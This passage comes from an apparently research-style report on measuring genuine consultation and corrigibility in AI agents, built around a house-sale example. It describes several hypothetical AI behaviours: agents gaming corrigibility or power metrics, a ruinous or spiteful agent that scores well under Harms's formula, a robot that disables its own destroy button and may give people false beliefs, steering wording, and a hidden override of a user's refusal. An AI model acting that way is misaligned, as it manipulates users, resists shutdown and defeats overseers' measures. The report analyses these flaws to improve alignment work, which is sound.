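The follower's channel has a capacity of 1 bit, while the ignorer's and the predictor's have zero. The contrarian's channel also has a capacity of 1 bit, because anyone who knows the agent's habits can recover the user's answer from its action. The trifler's capacity is 1 bit too, because the day it signs reveals what the user said.

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it observes afterwards. A driver with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, because they can bring about more outcomes. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) notes that their formula assumes the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance. A later version by Capdepuy lets the agent react to what it sees along the way.

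*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its actions. It proves that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of whatever the agent is interacting with. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's moves, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. Likewise, in a consultation, the agent's openness to the user equals the user's influence over the agent.

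Abel and colleagues also distinguish potential influence from actual influence. An agent that would respond to any input still has no plasticity if its surroundings could not have turned out differently. The steerer is in this position if its wording always leads the human to the same answer. Its channel has a capacity of 1 bit because it would follow either answer, but the answer never varies and so carries no information.

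The slanted wording described earlier gets "plan 1" from every user who wants it and from four in five of the others. With this wording, the steerer's actions carry 0.47 bits about the answers but only 0.11 bits about V, what the users wanted. With a fair question, they would have carried a full bit about V. The 0.11 figure measures how much of the answer still depends on the person, which the shoe test left open. But the predictor also gets a full bit when influence is measured from V.

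Mutual information can also serve as a reward. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) describes simulated agents that are rewarded for influencing one another and for responding to one another. The second reward depends on how much information an agent's actions carry about what it has just seen the other do. This gives an agent a reason to listen, but it also gains if people's answers become less predictable. Suppose nine users in ten want plan 2 and say so. If an agent follows every answer, its actions carry 0.47 bits of information about the answers. If it asks so confusingly that users answer at random, and still follows every answer, its actions carry a full bit, even though the answers no longer reflect what users want.

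### Influence over the agent's later policy

People may want to change how the agent will behave in future, as well as what it does next. Turner proposed a measure of this in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*. Let π_H be the human's policy and π_A the agent's policy now, let π_A′ be the agent's policy at some later time, and let s be the current state of the world. The measure is

M = max over P(π_H) of I(π_H; π_A′ | s, π_A)

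M is the most information that the human's policy can pass to the agent's later policy, given the current situation. If the agent disables the human before they can change anything, M is zero. If the human can change one yes-or-no setting per turn, M starts low and rises with the number of turns.

Turner stresses that copying a person's movements doesn't count, because the copier's policy stays the same. By this measure the follower may score zero, because it carries out the plan the user names for this house but doesn't change its rule for handling answers. It would score higher if it also obeyed the user's instruction to put tenants first in all future sales.

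In Turner's example, a human and an AI are deciding whether to paint a room red or blue, and the human can type a new policy for the AI into a terminal. An AI that disables the terminal, or always forces one colour, gets the lowest possible score. Manipulation lowers the score in proportion to how often it overrides the human, but persuasion doesn't lower it, because the human could adopt a policy of ignoring persuasion. Turner stipulates which moves count as manipulation, and a commenter objected that in practice an AI could use any form of manipulation the designer forgot to list.

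Turner and several commenters pointed out further problems. A trivial choice adds as much to the score as an important one. Letting the user set thirty on-off options for the layout of the receipts adds 30 bits, while letting them choose between the developer and the tenants adds one. One commenter expected an AI that maximised M to look for trivial choices to offer, because large changes to its policy could stop it from collecting more influence for the human later. In the commenter's view, it would first offer control over its reactions to situations that will never arise.

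The measure also doesn't depend on whether the choices are any good. A commenter imagined 10^30 good policies for the AI and 10^50 bad ones, since there are usually many more ways for things to go wrong. A free choice among all the good policies scores about 100 bits, while a free choice among only the bad ones scores about 166.

M is a maximum over every policy the human might adopt, including ones no sane person would choose. In one commenter's example, an AI promises to follow any instruction from a person who first enters its torture chamber. This gives the human a very wide channel to the AI, but nobody will ever use it. The same commenter gave the milder case of someone shut in a box with a password-locked computer that fully controls the AI. Another commenter suggested weighting each policy by how hard it would be for the person to find it and switch to it.

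Turner replied that the measure was meant to capture one part of corrigibility and wasn't a proposal for solving it. The post itself warns that a capable AI should not optimise this quantity. One commenter thought a useful version would have to weight changes by how much people care about them, and for that reason preferred Turner's idea of non-obstruction.

### Scoring influence by what the human wants

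Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a measure in 2024 that does take people's wishes into account. It is the measure of power in the proposal, described earlier, that also compares people's values with a do-nothing baseline. In this report's letters it is

Power = E[U_v(O(w, H_v))] − E[U_v(O(w, H_w))]

We draw two sets of wishes, v and w, independently from a list of possible ones. H_v is the answer that someone with wishes v would give. O(w, h) is the outcome when the user's real wishes are w and the answer is h. The outcome can depend on w directly, because the agent may be able to read the user's wishes from emails or body language. U_v measures how good the outcome is for someone with wishes v.

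In the first term, a user who actually wants w gives the answer of someone who wants v, as if by mistake, and we judge the outcome by v. This term is high only if the outcome depends on what the user says. In the second term, the user gives their own answer, and we still judge the outcome by v. This is the baseline, because it measures how well someone who wants v could expect to do if another person's answer decided the outcome.

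Harms illustrates an earlier version of the formula with a queen ordering dinner. Pizza is worth 80 to her, cake 10 and broccoli −50, and she orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time. If her servants bring her order 70 per cent of the time, her power is about 31. If they always bring it, her power is about 57. If they ignore her orders and read her face to find out what she wants most, she always gets pizza but her power is zero.

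The designer sets a weight for each possible wish in advance, with simpler wishes counting for more. If the weights instead matched how likely people are to have each wish, an agent could raise the score by making people's wishes more varied.

For the house sale, suppose that wanting plan 1 and wanting plan 2 each get half the weight, and that the user's utility is 1 for the right plan and 0 for the wrong one. The follower gets 1 on the first term, because the outcome always fits the answer, and 0.5 on the second, because another person's answer suits v half the time, so its score is 0.5. The steerer in the table uses the same slanted wording as before.

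| Agent | Capacity from answer to action (bits) | Information from wishes to action (bits) | Harms's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ignorer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrarian | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Steerer | 1 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Predictor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trifler | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike either of the information measures, Harms's measure scores the follower well above the other five. It gives the contrarian a negative score because the user would do better if somebody else answered. The trifler scores zero because the signing day doesn't matter to the user.

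### A high score for doing harm

In November 2025 Harms announced that the formula had a serious flaw. Suppose an agent can bring about a ruinous outcome worth −10 to everyone, whichever plan they wanted. The agent learns the user's wishes from old emails and compares them with the user's answer. It obeys the answer if the two differ, but brings about the ruinous outcome if they match.

In the first term, v and w are independent, so the answer matches the user's real wishes half the time. The agent then causes ruin, for −10. The other half of the time it obeys the answer, for 1. The average is −4.5. In the second term the answer always comes from the user's own wishes, so it always matches and the result is always −10. The score is

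−4.5 − (−10) = 5.5

This is eleven times the follower's score. The agent's score rises as the ruin gets worse. If ruin is worth −r, the agent scores (1 + r)/2, which is 50.5 for an outcome worth −100.

A real user who wants plan 1 normally says "plan 1". That answer matches the user's wishes, so the agent causes ruin in nearly every real conversation. It behaves well only when a user's answer goes against their own wishes.

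The score rises because the harm appears mostly in the term that the formula subtracts. When v and w are the same, the two terms are equal and cancel, whatever the agent does, so ruin does not lower its score. When v and w differ, the agent obeys in the first term and causes ruin in the second, and both raise the score. A longer list of wishes makes the problem worse. With a hundred equally weighted wishes, each for a different plan, the follower scores 0.99 and the ruinous agent scores 10.89.

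Harms had seen part of the problem in 2024, when he noted that an agent could raise the score by ensuring that a world suited to one set of wishes would be terrible by the standards of others. He wrote that this needed more thought, and warned against putting formulas of this kind at the centre of an AI's training. But Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, suggested formal metrics as one of several ways to train a language model to be corrigible. Agents would practise with simulated humans and earn a reward for scoring well on such a metric, citing Harms's 2024 work, and the most successful runs would then serve as training examples. Rewarding an agent with the exact formula, in a simulation where it could tell what the humans wanted, would have favoured the ruinous strategy.

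### Two repairs

Harms considered two changes to the formula. The simpler one keeps only the first term:

Power = E[U_v(O(w, H_v))]

The other keeps the subtraction but adds a third set of wishes, u, which we draw independently of the first two:

Power = E[U_v(O(w, H_v))] − E[U_v(O(u, H_w))]

The answer now matches the user's real wishes no more often in the second term than in the first, so the agent can no longer tell which term it is in by comparing the answer with those wishes.

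The table also includes a spiteful follower, which obeys every answer but makes the outcome worth −10 to anyone who wanted the other plan. For example, if the user chooses the developer, it has the tenants thrown out in the middle of the night. A user who only wanted the money is no worse off.

| Agent | Original formula | First term only | With a third set of wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
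| Ignorer | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ruins everything if the answer matches | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.25 |
| Spiteful follower | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

The third set of wishes removes the reward for ruin, but the spiteful follower still gets 5.5. The formula still subtracts what the outcome is worth to people with other wishes, so the agent gains by making the outcome worse for them. Harms's own objections were that this repair complicates the formula, keeps the subtraction, and doesn't seem to express what people mean by power.

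Using only the first term gives no reward for spite or ruin. But the score no longer has a natural zero, since it is still 0.5 when the user's answer makes no difference. Harms worried most about unclear answers. If the user only says "do something sensible", the agent gets the best score by serving whichever wishes have the most weight on the list. If controlling the user's savings would make nine in ten of those wishes easier to satisfy, the agent might take control of the savings and wait for a clearer instruction. The agent would also have a reason to help the user answer clearly, because a clear answer lets it score higher, but Harms did not find this reassuring enough.

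One reply to Harms was more hopeful about this version. If the wishes on the list are fairly short-term goals, a designer could learn from data how common each one is and weight them accordingly, instead of favouring simple wishes. This would probably prevent some strange defaults. If the human's answer were unclear, the agent would still act on what people usually want, and the designer would have to finalize the weights before the agent could influence the data.

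Harms abandoned the formula and kept it only as a warning. He still thinks corrigibility is a good aim, but he mainly concluded that people shouldn't trust his mathematics, because other researchers had also read the formula without reporting the problem.

The formula averages over every pairing of real wishes with answers, and most of these pairings never occur. With a hundred equally weighted wishes, the answer matches the user's real wishes in only 1 per cent of the pairings, although it matches them in nearly every real conversation. Even if we drop the subtraction and keep only the first term, an agent that causes ruin whenever the answer matches scores 0.89, compared with 1 for the follower. The agent has no reason to cause ruin, but doing so lowers its score only slightly, and a small advantage in the pairings that never occur could outweigh the loss. Turner's measure has the same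 weakness, because it includes policies that no human would adopt.

An agent that can tell real situations from imaginary ones can earn a high score in the imaginary ones and do anything in the real ones. Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience also covers situations that may never arise, such as a contented user asking the agent to stop, but it requires the agent to obey in all of them, so good behaviour in one case can't make up for harm in another. Harms's measure would be harder to exploit if a designer reported two figures separately. The first would be how good the outcome is for users who say what they want, and the second would be how well the outcome fits the answer when users say something else. With the payoffs above, the follower gets 1 and 1, the predictor 1 and 0, and the ruinous agent −10 and 1.

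### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by the number of goals they could reach if they tried. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version of the measure from a list of axioms. For each possible goal g, let C_g be the probability that the person would reach it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Their power in bits is

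log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than uncertain ones, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. Someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power. Someone who could reach any of four goals, but each only with probability one half, has none.

In the house sale, the follower gives the user 1 bit of influence and the ignorer gives none. An agent that follows the answer 90 per cent of the time gives log₂(2 × 0.81) = 0.70 bits. With the contrarian, the user's influence depends on how they behave. Users who know that it does the opposite of what they say can get whichever plan they want, but those who answer sincerely never get the plan they ask for.

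This measure avoids the flaw in Harms's formula because it subtracts nothing, so harm to one possible goal never raises the score. Heitzig and Potham's robot also forms no beliefs about what people want, so it can't compare a user's answer with their real wishes.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, relate this kind of power to empowerment through an intermediate quantity. They call it goal revelation, the information that events carry about the goal a person was pursuing. If people can reliably reach their goals, goal revelation must be high, and so empowerment must be high too, but neither implication holds in reverse.

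In one of their examples, a robot chooses what a person's controls will do for the next three steps. If it connects the controls to seven switches that have nothing to do with the person's four goals, the person has 9 bits of empowerment but can't reach any of the goals. If it connects the controls to the goals instead, the person can reach all four but has only 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the switches and so, like the trifler, give the person influence only over things that don't affect their goals.

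In another example, each of two buttons brings about the goal on its label 90 per cent of the time. Someone then swaps what the buttons do. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still tell what the person was trying to do. But the swapped buttons, like the contrarian, never give the person what they want.

Even without such traps, the measures often give different results. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state 58 per cent of the time. For goal revelation and the lower bound that people's power to reach goals sets on it, the figure was only 42 per cent.

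Counting goals doesn't settle which choices are important. If the list includes "sign on Monday" and "sign on Friday" as separate goals, the trifler gives its user 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham want the list to cover anything a person might want, so a large choice among bad outcomes can also score highly. They suggest that a designer could weight the goals by what the robot learns about people's actual wishes. This would help with both problems, but it would also gradually turn the robot into a player of an assistance game, which needs people's answers less and less.

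### What an agent does to raise people's power

Heitzig and Potham found that a robot that tries to raise people's power has its own reason to consult them. In their example, a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching a goal by 1 per cent. If the robot obeys the first order, the person's chance of getting what they want, discounted for delay, is 0.891. If it first asks for one confirmation, starting again whenever the person fails to confirm, this rises to 0.964. With two confirmations it is 0.958, so the robot asks for one. It then obeys the confirmed order, because otherwise the person couldn't reach the goal. The robot needs no bonus for asking and doesn't have to be unsure what the person wants.

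It also limits how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have too many. According to Heitzig and Potham, a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could and have no reason to ask for confirmation, since channel capacity doesn't account for human error.

But the same robot may refuse some of the most important orders. Heitzig and Potham analysed a case in which the robot can enable or disable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. For most settings of the model, it disables the destroy button because losing its help would permanently reduce the goals people can reach. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to press it often or considers its own help very valuable. This robot isn't obedient by Carey and Everitt's standard. It may also give people false beliefs about how others will behave,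 if true beliefs would make it harder for people to reach their goals.

Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. This is a weak defence when the question is whether the formula measures the right thing. They do allow for error, though, by having their robot choose higher-scoring actions more often but not always the highest-scoring one, because the formula almost certainly misses some aspects of power. This limits the damage if the formula is slightly wrong. It would help much less with a formula like Harms's, which scores ruin far above obedience.

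The experimental evidence is still limited. In a simple grid world, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot to increase the power of a person behind a locked door, without telling it where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. The grid world had only one person to help, and nobody could ask the robot to stop.

When more than one person is involved, increasing one person's power can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested assistants in grid worlds with a user and a bystander. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander 56 per cent of the time when it had to move around the grid itself, and 31 per cent when it could move boxes from anywhere. For an assistant that tried to infer the user's goal, the rates were 61 and 58 per cent. In the house sale, the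 tenants are the bystanders. Heitzig and Potham's formula for groups partly protects them by giving extra weight to people with little power. At one natural setting of the formula, no gain to the seller could make up for taking away a tenant's last yes-or-no choice.

A user can also have many options and choose badly because of something the agent led them to believe. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) proposes a definition of disempowerment for real conversations with AI assistants. A conversation disempowers a user to the extent that it moves them towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or actions that don't fit their values. For example, an assistant might convince someone that a forest with endangered species is degraded scrubland. An agent that let the user believe the developer would keep the house standing would also disempower them, even if it then carried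 out whichever plan they named. False beliefs are the easiest of the three to check. Judging whether a value is authentically someone's own again requires choosing a baseline, which is difficult.

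## Whether genuine consultation needs an answer that could change the result

A test of consultation can also go wrong by failing an agent that consulted people honestly. By the counterfactual definition, an agent that received one answer must have been ready to act differently on another. In four situations this may ask too much:

- The user agrees with the plan that the agent already favoured.
- The agent weighs an objection and goes ahead anyway, for a good reason.
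- The agent asks five people, and they all say yes.
- The agent acts on a yes, but would also have gone ahead after a no.

### Agreement and good reasons to overrule

Under the definition, consultation is genuine if different answers would lead to different actions, even if asking doesn't change the agent's plan. Suppose the house-selling agent favours plan 1, asks the user and hears "plan 1". It then does what it would have done without asking, and the user may feel that the question was a formality. But an agent that follows the user's answer still passes, because it would have carried out plan 2 if the user had said "plan 2". Agreement counts against an agent only under a cruder test that measures how often asking changes its plan. By that test, an agent that usually guesses its user's wishes correctly would look worse than one that usually guesses wrong.

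Suppose the user leaves the choice of buyer to the agent but tells it to consult the tenants first. The tenants object to the developer because they think they would have to move out in December. The agent checks the draft contract, finds that they can stay until June, and sells to the developer. If "we object" and "we don't object" are the only answers in the model, the agent fails the test, because it would have sold to the developer after either. But the tenants could also have told the agent that a bank had just offered them a mortgage and that they could match the developer's price. If the agent would then have sold to them, the tenants could have changed the result, although their actual objection didn't.

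The same goes for the agent that was 95 per cent sure its user wanted plan 1 and went ahead with it despite a bare "plan 2". Suppose the user also explains that they wrote the old emails before they had met the tenants, and that answers with an explanation like this are right 99 times in 100. The probability that the user wants plan 1 is then

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16

and the agent sells to the tenants. So whether this agent's question was empty depends partly on whether the user had room to explain. If the agent offered only two buttons, neither of them could have changed what it did.

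It also matters whose decision it is. The tenants are giving advice, which an agent can take seriously without following. A user who owns the house and says "don't sell" is refusing permission, and an agent that carefully weighs the refusal and then sells has not respected it, however good its reasons. Being open to persuasion is enough when an agent asks for advice, but when it asks for permission it must obey a no, as Carey and Everitt require for a stop request.

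### Five people who all say yes

Suppose five siblings have inherited the house. The agent asks each of them whether to sell to the developer, planning to follow the majority, and all five say yes. If any one had said no, the vote would have been 4 to 1 and the agent would still have sold. None of the five answers passes the counterfactual test, although the agent would have done whatever most of the siblings wanted. The result is overdetermined, meaning that more siblings said yes than a majority required.

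We could instead ask how likely each answer was to matter before anyone gave it. A sibling decides the vote if the other four split 2 to 2. If those four answer independently and are each as likely to say yes as no, 6 of the 16 equally likely combinations of answers are even splits, so the probability is 6/16, or 0.375. By this standard measure of voting power, each sibling has a substantial share. But the result depends on those assumptions. If each sibling is 90 per cent likely to say yes, still answering independently, the probability of an even split is 6 × 0.9² × 0.1², or about 0.05. The siblings would then seem to have little influence merely because they tend to agree.

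Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that applies after the vote. They count the smallest number of other things, N, that would have to change before the result depended on a particular person's vote. That person's degree of responsibility for the result is

1 / (N + 1)

or 0 if their vote was not a cause of the result at all. At 5 to 0, two of the other siblings would have to switch to no, making the vote 3 to 2, before any remaining yes became decisive. So N is 2 and each sibling has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. At 4 to 1, each of the four who said yes gets 1/2, and at 3 to 2 each of the three gets 1. In Chockler and Halpern's own example of an 11 to 0 election, each voter gets 1/6. The shares don't have to add up to 1, and for the five siblings they add up to 5/3. According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification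 and Beyond*, the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people share out responsibility.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect before acting, given what they know. With coin-flip siblings, someone about to say yes should expect

(6/16) × 1 + (4/16) × 1/2 + (1/16) × 1/3 = 0.52

The first term is the 0.375 from before. The other two terms come from votes in which the yes is one of several that would have been enough.

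Being responsible for the result is still not quite the same as being genuinely consulted. If four siblings say yes to the sale and one says no, the dissenter's degree of responsibility for the sale is 0, which is correct because they opposed it. But the agent consulted them just as genuinely as the others, and it would have counted their no in the same way in a closer vote. Whether the vote is 5 to 0 or 4 to 1, each sibling's answer would have decided the matter under some combination of the others' answers.

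The combination of answers that would make a person's answer decisive has to be one that could occur. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter casts eight votes, and a second voter still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 because they would become decisive if the first split those votes 4 to 4. If the agent gives the eldest sibling eight votes and the other four one each, but the eldest can only answer yes or no, that split is impossible. The eldest always decides, so consulting the other four isn't genuine. Chockler and Halpern allow for this by letting the modeller rule out unreasonable combinations.

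### A yes with a hidden override

Suppose the agent asks its user for permission to sell the house to the developer. The user says yes, and the agent sells because of that answer. A second part of the agent's program would have sold the house anyway if the user had said no, but it never runs.

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a case with this structure to argue that people can be morally responsible for an action even if they could not have acted differently. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can force him but would rather not reveal his intentions, so he will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, since Black played no part in what happened.

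The agent's override played no part in the sale either, and the user's yes also counts as its cause under the theory of causation behind Chockler and Halpern's measure. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw is the cause because, if we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle would have survived without her throw. If we likewise hold fixed that the override didn't run, the sale depends on the yes, which gets a degree of responsibility of 1. One might object that we can't sensibly imagine a no without the override, because the override never fails. We would then have to remove the override first, which counts as one change, and the yes would get 1/2. Either way, the yes is a cause of the sale, even though no answer the user could have given would have stopped it.

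In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza accept Frankfurt's verdict and try to explain it. They think Jones is responsible because the process that actually produced his action was his own and was responsive to reasons. To check its responsiveness, we keep the process the same, leave Black out, and imagine that Jones has a good reason to do something else. Using that process, Jones must recognise such reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, and he must act on one in at least one possible situation.

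This works well for the agent that overruled the tenants. The process that led it to sell to the developer would have led it to sell to the tenants if they had matched the price. Requiring an understandable pattern also excludes an agent that would reconsider only if the tenants reported that the house had burned down. But acting on one good reason in one possible situation is a low standard. An agent could recognise every argument the tenants made, write a fair summary of each, and be moved only by the most extreme. That may be enough to hold somebody responsible for their actions, but the tenants would gain little from talking to such an agent.

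The same method gives a strange result for the hidden override. If we leave the override out, the rest of the program sells after a yes and stops after a no, so it responds to the user perfectly and the consultation would count as genuine. That seems wrong whether or not Frankfurt was right about Jones.

 

Frankfurt's case concerns whether Jones is responsible for what he did. By analogy, the user who said yes authorised the sale and can't complain that the agent sold without their agreement. But people want an agent to ask permission so that they can stop a plan they reject, and this user couldn't have stopped the sale.

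Black is also a separate person from Jones, whereas the override is part of the agent that asked the question. The ignorer can be described as an agent that follows a yes and has an override for a no, since the two act alike whatever the answer. If we could leave out the override when testing one, we could do so when testing the other, and the ignorer would pass. The test therefore has to cover everything the agent would do after each answer.

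Consultation can still be genuine if someone other than the agent would override the user's answer. Suppose a court would have ordered the sale of the house to the developer whatever the user said, but neither the user nor the agent knew this, and the agent would have stopped after a no. The agent still consulted the user sincerely. So the agent's own action has to depend on the answer, but the final outcome doesn't have to. If the agent had known about the court and kept quiet, it would have misled the user about what a no could achieve.

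### What English law requires

English courts often have to decide whether a public body that kept to its original plan had genuinely consulted people about it. In *Gunning*, a case from 1985, a judge quashed a council's decision to close two schools and accepted four requirements that a barrister, Stephen Sedley, had proposed. The UK Supreme Court, in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), endorsed them:

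1. The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals and respond intelligently.
3. It must allow enough time for this.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides.

None of these obliges the body to do what people tell it. According to Hywel Dda University Health Board's *The nature of public consultation*, consultations are not votes in which the greatest numbers automatically win. The body may also favour one plan from the start. In a library closure case quoted in ALBA's *Consultation and Legitimate Expectations*, the judge saw no conflict between consulting on a preferred plan and keeping an open mind. There was no evidence that the council would have refused to reconsider if somebody had made a strong enough case. The agent showed the tenants the same kind of openness.

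An older ruling, which IRPA (2007) reproduces, described the essence of consultation as a genuine invitation to give advice, "extended with a receptive mind". It also held that posting a letter that never arrived was only an attempt to consult.

Courts have been strict about what must still be undecided when a consultation begins. Landmark Chambers' *Consultation* cites a case in which an authority consulted too late, inviting comments on how to soften the effects of a decision it had already made. In another, a council could lawfully consult on timing and implementation alone because it had already lawfully settled the principle. The trifler always sells to the developer but lets the answer decide the day. Its question is empty because it asks which plan to choose, and it would be in a better position if it asked only about the day. Landmark Chambers also cites a case in which a council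 failed to consider responses conscientiously because it never addressed one respondent's main point.

*Moseley* shows that a consultation can be unlawful even when the answers affect the result. Haringey council had to design its own council tax relief scheme after the government cut funding for the relief. It wrote to 36,000 households and presented a reduction in their relief as the unavoidable result of the cut. It didn't mention that it could instead raise council tax, spend less on services or use its reserves. Partly because of the responses, the council exempted disabled people from the reduction. The Supreme Court still held the consultation unlawful. Lord Reed, one of the judges, explained that people who didn't know how else the council might cover the shortfall could hardly express an intelligent view on its scheme.

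Misleading information can do similar damage. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Clifford v SSWP* (2025), the judge examined a government consultation on disability benefits. Saving money was at least as important a motive as helping people into work, but the consultation documents didn't mention the savings. Nor did they make clear that people moved to another category would lose £390.06 a month, and a simplified version gave the impression that nobody would lose money. Even if ministers had followed every response, those responses would have been about a different policy from the one the government was proposing.

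### When proper consultation would have made no difference

Green and Rowlands (2026), in *Making a difference*, explain that when a public body had consulted badly or not at all, courts used to have discretion to refuse a remedy if the outcome would inevitably have been the same. Section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, which Parliament added in 2015, turned this discretion into a duty and lowered the threshold. The High Court must now refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been "substantially different" without the unlawful conduct. It can depart from this rule only for reasons of exceptional public interest.

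In this counterfactual test, the court imagines that the body had behaved lawfully and that people had given whatever answers they would have given. The test for agents instead keeps the consultation as it was and varies the answer. Suppose a council forgets to consult a hundred people who would all have agreed with its plan, but it would have dropped the plan if they had objected. Their answers could have mattered, but consulting them would have changed nothing, so the court would find a breach and might still have to refuse a remedy. A council that had closed its mind presumably can't argue that it would have ignored everyone anyway, because its closed mind is part of the unlawful conduct that the court has to assume didn't happen.

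Judges have been wary of this exercise. In *Bradbury v Brecon Beacons National Park Authority* (2025), the Court of Appeal warned courts not to predict what an authority would have done, because they could easily end up judging the plan themselves. It said they should look at how the error affected the decision the authority actually made. The authority had approved roofs over two farmyards without first seeing the final assessments of their effect on a protected river. The finished assessments called for the same planning conditions the authority had already imposed, and the objectors could have raised all their other concerns without seeing them. The court therefore refused a remedy.

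The court reached the opposite result in a case about 473 new houses on the Isle of Wight, which Green and Rowlands describe. The council had failed to publish an agreement with the developer, so the public couldn't comment on how much the developer should contribute. A remedy remained available because the court couldn't tell whether comments would have changed the amount. Jackson, in *The "highly likely" test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, describes a similar ruling about an immigration official's discretion. Nobody had considered using the discretion, and because the government gave no evidence of how it would have done so, the court could only speculate.

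The courts disagreed on this point in a recent case from Bromley, in London. The council had decided to close an adult education centre without consulting the people with learning difficulties who used it. In January 2026 the High Court held, in *BUJ, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Bromley*, that the council should have consulted them, but refused a remedy because it found that nothing they said could have changed the outcome. The Court of Appeal reversed this in July and quashed the closure. According to Solicitors Journal's *R (BUJ) v London Borough of Bromley* (2026), the appeal court noted that the council had already changed its plans for the site, and might have been persuaded to keep some classes there alongside new housing. The court thought it possible, and perhaps probable, that the council would decide the same way again, but not highly likely. It also declined to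 rule that a failure to consult always makes a difference. The council must now consult the 99 users and their carers before it decides, and may still close the centre, as Local Government Lawyer (2026) reported in *Lack of consultation sees Court of Appeal quash decision by council*.

A consultation can therefore be worth having even if the answer will probably not change the result. In *Moseley*, Lord Wilson said that, besides improving decisions, consulting people spares them a sense of injustice and, in a case like Haringey's, reflects a democratic principle. But these reasons don't remove the need for an answer that could change the result. People who discovered that nothing they said could have mattered would probably feel the injustice more sharply for having been asked.

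### The dependence that remains

The four cases call for a weaker condition than the original one. Let h and h′ be answers that a person could realistically give, including any reasons they might add, and let k be a realistic set of answers from everyone else. An agent that asks for advice should satisfy

A_{h,k} ≠ A_{h′,k} for some h, h′ and k

where A is what the agent itself does, overrides included, about the matter it raised. The user who agrees with the agent meets this condition if a different answer would have changed the plan. The tenants meet it if a better offer would have won the agent over, and each sibling meets it because the other four might have split evenly. The agent with the hidden override does not, because it sells to the developer after every answer.

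For permission, the condition has to be stronger. The agent must stop after any refusal, even one without reasons, not just a well-argued one. If the five siblings have agreed to decide by majority, only a majority's refusal has to stop the sale.

The test depends heavily on what "realistically" covers. If it covers everything a person could say, an agent passes even if only an answer nobody would ever give could change its decision. If it covers only the answers people usually give, an agent may fail because its users happen to agree with it. English courts ask whether a strong enough case would have changed the authority's mind, and they judge what counts as strong enough from the facts of each dispute. An agent's designer would have to set at least part of that standard before knowing what the dispute will be about.

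## Estimating the dependence by experiment

An auditor checking whether an agent meets this condition can watch it consult someone, but will see only one answer and what the agent does next, not what it would have done after a different answer. Medicine has the same difficulty. Mueller, Li and Pearl point out that a patient benefits from a treatment if they would do well with it and badly without it. No experiment can establish this for one patient, because nobody can test both possibilities on the same person.

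If the auditor saved the complete state of a software agent and its surroundings just before the answer arrived, they can reload it, change "yes" to "no" and let the agent carry on. But agents built on language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even two reruns with the same answer can end differently. The method also assumes that the agent behaves in a rerun as it would in a real sale.

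Suppose the house-selling agent asks its user for permission to sell to the developer. The auditor might want to estimate

- the average effect, which is how much more often the agent sells after a "yes" than after a "no" when a coin toss sets the answer,
- the decisive share, which is the proportion of runs in which the agent would have sold after a "yes" but not after a "no", or
- whether the answer was decisive in one particular sale.

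The average effect is the easiest to estimate, but a user who complains about their own sale wants to know about that sale.

### From an average to a share of runs

Suppose the auditor sets the answer at random in many test sales, and the agent sells in 90 per cent of runs after "yes" and 40 per cent after "no". The average effect is 50 percentage points. These results are consistent with the answer being decisive in half of the runs, but also with other shares.

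| What the agent would do in a given run | Share of runs, lowest case | Share of runs, highest case |
|---|---|---|
| Sell after "yes", stop after "no" | 50% | 60% |
| Stop after "yes", sell after "no" | 0% | 10% |
| Sell after either answer | 40% | 30% |
| Stop after either answer | 10% | 0% |

Both columns give 90 per cent after "yes" and 40 per cent after "no", so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the general limits. If D is the decisive share, then

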